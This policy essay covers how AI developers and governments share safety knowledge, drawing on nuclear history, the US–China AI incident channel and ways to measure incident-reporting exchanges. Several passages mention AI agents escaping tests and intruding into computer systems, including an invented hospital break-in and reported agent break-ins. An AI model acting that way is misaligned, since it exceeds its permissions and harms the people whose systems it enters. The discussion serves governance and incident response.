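The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that the United States has only sometimes shared nuclear safety technology with other countries, even though an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere could endanger everyone. In *Keep your enemies safer*, he used interviews and archives to study four cases. The United States shared basic safety and security technology with the Soviet Union in 1961–1963 and complex technology with Russia in 1994–2007, but withheld complex technology from China in 1990–1999 and from Pakistan in 1998–2003.

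The Soviet case concerned the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early versions were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons. Soviet engineers who understood the idea could design locks for their own weapons.

More complex systems are harder to share this way. Engineers have to pass on practical knowledge that isn't in any manual, but without revealing how the weapon works, which is difficult unless the experts on both sides know and trust each other. Ding therefore argues that whether a country can share a technology depends partly on the technology's features, as well as on the usual political drawbacks and the risk of spreading weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the same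 history to argue for building up contact between American and Chinese experts.

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust between scientists from the effect of politics. In the 1990s, Russian scientists worked with Americans, but the Russian government also wanted help, and the United States badly wanted Russia's weapons to be secure. Still, the distinction between simple and complex technology applies well to AI. Company B's lesson in the earlier example, that a filter should check a whole conversation, can be stated in one sentence, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones takes data, many trials and engineers who remember what went wrong.

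Nuclear history is less helpful on one point, because an AI safeguard can also make the product better, whereas a lock on a bomb doesn't make the explosion bigger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's answers, made models both safer and much more useful. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) often compared AI with nuclear weapons but concluded that the two differ fundamentally and that AI needs its own ways of managing risk.

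### Existing channels and what passes through them

Government institutes share **test methods and results**. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. China is not a member.

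The network's pilot exercise used testing software from Britain and Singapore. The institutes found that small differences in how they ran a test could noticeably change a model's score, which matters if one government wants to rely on another's results. In a second exercise, published in June 2025, they tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Mandarin. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well outside English. People also had to check the grades given by another AI model, because it made mistakes. A later exercise tested AI agents. The institutes have so far learned more from these exercises about testing than about the dangers of any particular frontier model.

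The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published evidence on AI safety. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version of May 2024, along with the EU and the UN. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report gives officials in different countries a common account of what researchers know and where they disagree. Because it relies on public evidence, it can't be used to warn others about a flaw that a company has just found. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments may push for such reviews to suit their national interests.

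The Singapore Consensus sets out **research priorities** for AI safety that researchers agreed on at a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. The researchers came from leading American AI companies and from universities in several countries, including Tsinghua University in Beijing. They divided the research into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems already in use. They also looked for work that competitors would gain from sharing. Chinese and American laboratories can see from the document that they are working on the same problem, but they cannot learn each other's results from it.

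At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the Safe AI Forum, senior scientists from China and the West discuss what would be too dangerous. They have met in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in 2024 they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they recommended joint research on verification. The participants don't represent their governments, so they can speak more freely but can't commit anyone to anything. Several advise officials at home.

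**Company practices** are shared through the reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run the framework since February 2025. Companies answer a standard set of questions about how they find risks, protect their models, handle incidents and do safety research. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supplied the first reports that April. The OECD publishes the answers, so a developer in Brazil can read how these four competitors decide whether a model is ready for release. But the OECD doesn't check the answers, so the framework is better for learning about methods than for finding out whether a company follows them.

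None of these channels could deliver an urgent warning from Washington to Beijing.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Trade negotiators then took over the talks. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up an AI dialogue during trade talks on 20–23 September and held its first session, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi then met at the White House, and both governments announced the dialogue and a separate channel for incidents.

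*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical but differ in informative ways.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
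| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Second agreement | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use the term. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who read the agreement that way might think it did not cover incidents with today's models.

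At a press briefing on 28 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, but that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump has rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments can still warn each other about an accident despite this disagreement, which may be why they agreed on a channel for communication but not on rules.

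On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. The threat from terrorist groups is a promising subject for discussion because neither government gains if they obtain such capabilities.

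It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. But English-language news had reported no separate session of the dialogue by 4 December. The governments may count the leaders' meeting as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

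The Shenzhen talks produced an understanding on weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newer understanding covers more decisions, but without a text the two governments may later remember it differently.

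The link with trade makes the dialogue vulnerable. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The leaders met anyway, but a larger dispute could lead either side to cancel a session on AI in protest. It would be safer to have technical staff run the incident channel, so that it stays open when the negotiators aren't talking.

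### What a first warning might contain

By 17 November the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about what should trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

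If the victim of the Hugging Face breach had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have covered it, but Chan's might not have, because the agents caused little lasting damage. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would quickly refer any incident that affected the control of nuclear weapons to the two leaders.

Suppose that an American developer's agent escapes from a test and enters the scheduling system of a hospital in Chengdu. This invented warning would give the hospital what it needs and reveal little about the model:

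- **What happened.** An AI agent entered the listed servers at 02:10 Beijing time on 4 March and changed some appointments.
- **Whether it is over.** The developer stopped the agent at 09:30 and has seen no activity since.
- **Who was behind it.** The agent was part of a commercial test. No government ordered the intrusion.
- **What to do.** Cancel the two listed passwords and compare the appointments with a backup from 3 March.
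- **What is uncertain.** The developer's records have a gap of 40 minutes, so the agent may have entered other systems.
- **What comes next.** A named official will answer questions at any hour and send an update within 12 hours.

The warning leaves out the model's results on the developer's tests, and it explains how the agent broke in only if the hospital needs that to close the hole. The hospital can check the times and servers against its own logs, but Chinese officials can't check the claim that nobody ordered the intrusion, and a government that had ordered it would make the same claim. They are more likely to believe it if earlier warnings have proved accurate, so it helps to use the channel for small incidents before a large one occurs. Regular test messages would also show that someone is there to answer.

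The US government can only share what it knows, and Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law yet, and China's rules may not cover an agent that escapes from a test. Until these gaps close, the developer should also contact the hospital directly or reach it through China's national computer emergency team, which already receives reports of hacking from abroad.

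### Choosing a channel for three kinds of knowledge

The same finding may need different treatment depending on whether it is shared with an ally or a rival. The table shows how this applies to a test method, an incident warning and a safeguard design.

| Knowledge | Between allies | Between rivals | What to hold back from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test method | Joint exercises in the institutes' network | Publication, then discussion at scientific meetings | Weapons questions and ways to get the best performance from a model |
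| An incident warning | The affected operator and its government's institute | The affected operator and the US–China channel | The method of attack, unless the victim needs it |
| A safeguard design | Confidential exchange between developers or institutes | The principle, in a published paper | Training data, code and anything that mainly improves the product |

Test methods need to be sorted by how much they reveal before Bessent and He discuss them. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, but the two governments can begin with procedure. They could compare which dangers a company must test for before release, how long testers get, and who can stop a release if the results are bad. These rules are closer to a protocol and reveal little about how to improve a model. Tests for false information or for safeguards in Chinese and English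 would be a reasonable next step, since American testers need help with Chinese and Chinese testers may want a check on their English.

Deciding how much to share is usually hardest for a safeguard design. A developer can publish the idea of checking whole conversations and let others build their own filters, much as Soviet engineers could build their own locks. If the design only works with the developer's training method, publishing the principle may not help a rival much, and engineers would have to visit. The two countries trust each other far less than Americans and Russians did in the 1990s, when that trust made such visits possible.

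### Leaked capabilities and shared ignorance

People who oppose exchange with a rival argue that safety and capability are hard to separate, and that nobody can take back a leaked technique. Bessent says American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On this view, a safeguard that makes a Chinese model more reliable also makes it a better competitor. It might also lead a developer to release a model that it would otherwise consider too dangerous.

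Supporters reply that a country can't protect itself from accidents in a system it knows nothing about. An AI agent that escapes in one country can reach computers in another within seconds, and the victim may mistake the accident for an attack. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say that safety talks can also show the United States how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. China can learn the same about the United States.

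One can compare the two arguments using a simple calculation. Let r be the amount by which sharing a safeguard reduces the chance of a serious accident, H the harm the accident would do to the sharing country, and C the harm to that country from making its rival more capable. Sharing is worthwhile if r × H is greater than C. Suppose, in invented units, that H is 1,000 and that sharing the full design of a safeguard lowers the chance of an accident from 3% to 2%. The benefit is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the design also improves the rival's models, and this does 15 units of harm, the country should keep the design secret. But if publishing only the principle lowers the chance by half as much and does 1 unit of harm, the benefit is 5 and the country should publish the principle.

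Nobody knows the true numbers, but the comparison shows why a single rule for sharing all safety knowledge would be a mistake. It also weakens a common argument for openness, that the rival will soon discover the safeguard anyway. If that is true, sharing the safeguard gives away little but also prevents few accidents. The argument works better for incident warnings, because the hospital in Chengdu needs to know about the intrusion today even if it would find out next month.

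Incident warnings also have the lowest C, since a list of affected servers doesn't improve anyone's model, so they are the best place for rivals to start. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. An incident channel would require little more cooperation, but the governments would have to name the people who answer it and agree on what those people will report.

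## Checking whether the exchange works

If the US–China incident channel carries three warnings in its first year and nine in its second, the increase alone won't show whether the exchange is improving or AI is becoming more dangerous. The number of warnings depends both on how much goes wrong and on how much of it people report.

### Why counting reports misleads

In a hypothetical example, several AI developers set up a system for reporting near misses. Over two years, near misses fall by half while staff become much more willing to report them.

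| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share that staff report | 5% | 20% |
| Reports | 50 | 100 |

Reports can double even as safety improves. The opposite case, in which reports fall as safety worsens, is more dangerous. If near misses rose from 500 to 1,000 and frightened staff reported 5% of them instead of 20%, reports would fall from 100 to 50, and the developers could present this as a success.

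To interpret the count, an auditor has to estimate the share of near misses that staff report. One way is to search randomly chosen logs for near misses and ask the people involved, in confidence, whether they filed a report. If the search finds 40 near misses and staff reported eight of them, or 20%, the 100 reports suggest about 500 near misses in total. But with a sample of only 40, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 36%, which means roughly 280 to 1,100 near misses, so the auditor couldn't rule out that nothing had improved. If the search instead found 400 near misses, of which staff had reported 80, the range would narrow to about 420 to 620. Even a large sample leaves out near misses that left no trace in the logs.

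Public incident counts have the same weakness. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held about 2,700 records for 2024, 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The monitor collects news stories and sorts them automatically, so the total also rises when journalists write more about AI or the OECD changes its methods. The World Internet Conference warns readers not to treat the growth in records as growth in incidents.

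The AI Incident Database also relies mostly on news stories, but people submit them and editors check them. By March 2025 it contained 4,743 reports about 962 incidents. The number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58, but this number is a poor guide to how serious an incident was or even how much attention it got. In *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), one frequent contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

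### Measures closer to the purpose

An exchange is supposed to get warnings to people who can use them before they suffer the same failure, and to make it safe to give those warnings. Five measures reflect these aims more closely than the number of reports does.

| Measure | Where the evidence comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to warning | The finder's logs and the coordinator's records | The company may start the clock late |
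| Share of recipients who act | Replies stating what each recipient checked or changed | A recipient may claim a check it never made |
| Repeated failures of a known kind | New incidents compared with past warnings | Wider use of AI raises the number |
| Retaliation cases | Complaints, lawsuits and interviews with former staff | Zero may mean that nobody dared to speak |
| Reporters' trust | An anonymous survey that includes people who have never reported | The most distrustful people may not answer |

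How long a warning takes depends heavily on the date it is measured from. OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack looks prompt if measured from when the company made the connection, but slow if measured from the June alert. An exchange should record both dates. It should also publish its longest delay, because averages can hide it. If five warnings take 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60 days, the median is four days, even though one group of users waited 60.

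The coordinator should count checks as well as repairs, because a recipient can use a warning properly and find nothing to fix, as Company C did in the earlier example when it tested its model. The coordinator should also occasionally ask to see the test results.

Repeated failures are probably the best evidence of whether organisations learn from each other, but they should be measured as a rate. If agents misuse leftover passwords ten times in 10,000 test runs one year and 15 times in 60,000 the next, the count has risen but the rate has fallen from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000.

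Someone also has to notice when a failure repeats an earlier one. Editors at the AI Incident Database link new reports to earlier incidents by hand, so patterns take longer to find. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tests software that compares the text of a new report with past incidents and ranks the likely matches. Using full descriptions instead of titles alone improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points on average. The software could save editors time, but matching two accounts of one event is probably easier than recognising the same fault in two different products.

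Retaliation complaints have to be considered together with staff trust, because a company with no complaints may treat people who report problems well, or its staff may have learned to keep quiet. Its written policy isn't enough to tell which is true. In the summer of 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which had a reasonable policy but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

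Good results on all five measures would not prove that the exchange caused them, since failures might fall because developers bought better monitoring software. An exchange that plans to add members could admit them in random order and compare those admitted with those still waiting, as long as everyone received urgent warnings. With only a dozen companies, the comparison would be weak, but still better than comparing one year with the next. Tracing individual warnings from sender to repair would add more direct evidence.

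### How often public incidents get a response

Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain a public response from the organisation that developed or used the AI system. They hoped companies would explain what had gone wrong, as software companies do when they disclose security flaws. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had a tagged response.

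Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and concluded that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. Others quoted companies answering journalists, often by blaming a supplier or the user. For example, after a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust it.

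Only five reports were official responses that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The study gives the total as 163 in one passage and 64 in another, but 163 fits the figure of 97%. The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. In all five, the company promised to learn from the incident but didn't explain what it had learned or would do differently.

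Incidents were more likely to draw a response when nobody knew who was responsible. These incidents, mostly involving deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response. By comparison, the same organisation had developed and used the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. With no company to answer for the harm, victims and the people around them responded. When someone circulated fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey school, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and lawmakers took up the issue.

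These percentages describe the database and can't be applied to AI incidents in general. Its sources are almost all in English, a few editors supplied many of the reports, and the press prefers surprising or controversial stories. The data end in March 2025, more than a year before OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their agents' break-ins. A company may also have repaired its system or compensated a victim without announcing it, so the study is good evidence that public explanations were rare, but not that companies did nothing.

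### What three comparisons measured

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on information sharing in its summer 2026 index. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai each received a D, while DeepSeek and Mistral received a D−. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. It gave the material to a panel of seven outside experts. The experts who graded a subject chose their own weights for its indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

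Only one of the ten indicators for information sharing directly covers reporting serious incidents to governments and peers. Others cover whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it has signed various voluntary codes, and how it lobbies on AI laws. A company also gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could therefore score lower because of its political views even if it warned its rivals about every flaw it found.

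Such an index captures almost no private exchange. Anthropic and Meta belong to the same Frontier Model Forum agreement, but their grades are far apart because the index mainly compares what they do in public. The institute also admits that it can't verify what companies tell it. It is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it has a reason to judge the industry harshly. Using outside graders reduces this problem, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the graders disagreed.

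*AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) shows a starker contrast between countries. It was published by AI Imperative 2030, a project of the American Security Project, a US think tank. AI Imperative 2030 reviewed 30 companies in December 2025 and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks from their products. The group openly wants an "open world" led by the United States to win the AI race. The result suits its argument, which doesn't make the result wrong but is a reason to check the criteria carefully.

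The American review gives credit for voluntary public reporting, which is more common in the United States. Chinese companies deal with regulators through filings and security assessments, and the Future of Life Institute thinks this may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary commitments. A company that reported a new threat only to its regulator would get no credit in the review, and reviewers who searched only in English could miss a warning in Chinese. But a filing that only officials can read doesn't help developers elsewhere, so the review may accurately reflect what outsiders can learn while being a poor guide to what Chinese companies report.

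The institute's grades also suggest that nationality explains less than the review implies. The three Chinese companies it graded scored about the same as the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The institute's reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference compared 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. It looked for "relatively stable arrangements", which generally meant rules or institutions with some record of use. It found them in:

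- 10 countries for disclosure and transparency reporting
- 6 countries for reporting incidents and sharing near misses
- 7 countries for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises

The near-miss figure also covers ordinary incident reporting, so it doesn't show how many countries collect near misses. EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one regulation can improve three countries' results. The researchers caution that arrangements they didn't find may still exist. They relied mainly on official sources, which contain little about private exchange between companies, and their cut-off date excluded the US–China incident channel.

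The conference has its own interests. A team in Beijing wrote most of the report, with contributions from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and China is one of the countries it assesses. The report also recommends the conference as a place for international exchange. But a Cambridge researcher co-led the project, foreign organisations contributed, and the report publishes its indicators and doesn't rank countries. The other co-leader, Zeng Yi, sat on the Future of Life Institute's panel, so the two assessments are not completely independent.

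None of the three comparisons measures how quickly a warning reached the people who needed it, or how many of them acted on it. They are more useful for finding missing laws and unpublished policies than for judging whether an exchange prevents harm.

### Signs that an exchange is failing

An exchange can publish a lot without giving anyone **usable detail**. A simple test is to hand a published warning to an engineer at another company and ask her to check her system for the fault. If she doesn't know where to start, the warning needs more detail or she needs access to a restricted version. The five official responses in the AI Incident Database would probably fail this test. Reports on the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car would do much better. Transport investigators published their findings, and a later study used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk.

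A channel can appear to work even if nobody uses it, because a company or country often gets credit just for setting it up. It is normal to receive few reports in the first year. A lack of reports suggests a problem when the logs contain near misses that staff never reported, or when staff don't know where to send a report. The operator can also announce a drill, send a harmless test warning and see who responds.

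People who report a problem and receive no reply have little reason to report another. An automatic receipt shouldn't count as a reply. Suppose a host acknowledges 95 of 100 reports but tells only 12 people what happened next. Its response rate could be 95% or 12%, depending on whether acknowledgments count, and the lower figure better predicts whether people will keep reporting.

Totals can also hide members who only receive findings. If one company supplies 55 of the 60 findings an exchange circulates in a year, the exchange would nearly stop without that company. Publishing the number of active contributors, which the Frontier Model Forum has not yet done, would reveal this without naming anyone.

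### Questions for an auditor

An auditor needs access to the exchange's records and permission to speak privately with the people who use it. The questions below are a reasonable start:

1. For ten findings chosen at random, when did someone first notice the problem, and when did the last affected organisation hear about it?
2. What did each recipient check or change, and can it show the evidence?
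3. Which failures happened again after a warning, and had the organisations concerned received it?
4. What share of the near misses in a random sample of logs did anyone report?
5. What happened to the jobs, pay and duties of people who reported a problem in the past two years?
6. Would staff who have never used the channel trust it, and if not, why?
7. Which members contributed nothing, and how much testing did they do?
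8. What has the exchange kept from the public, and who outside the companies agreed that publishing it would be dangerous?
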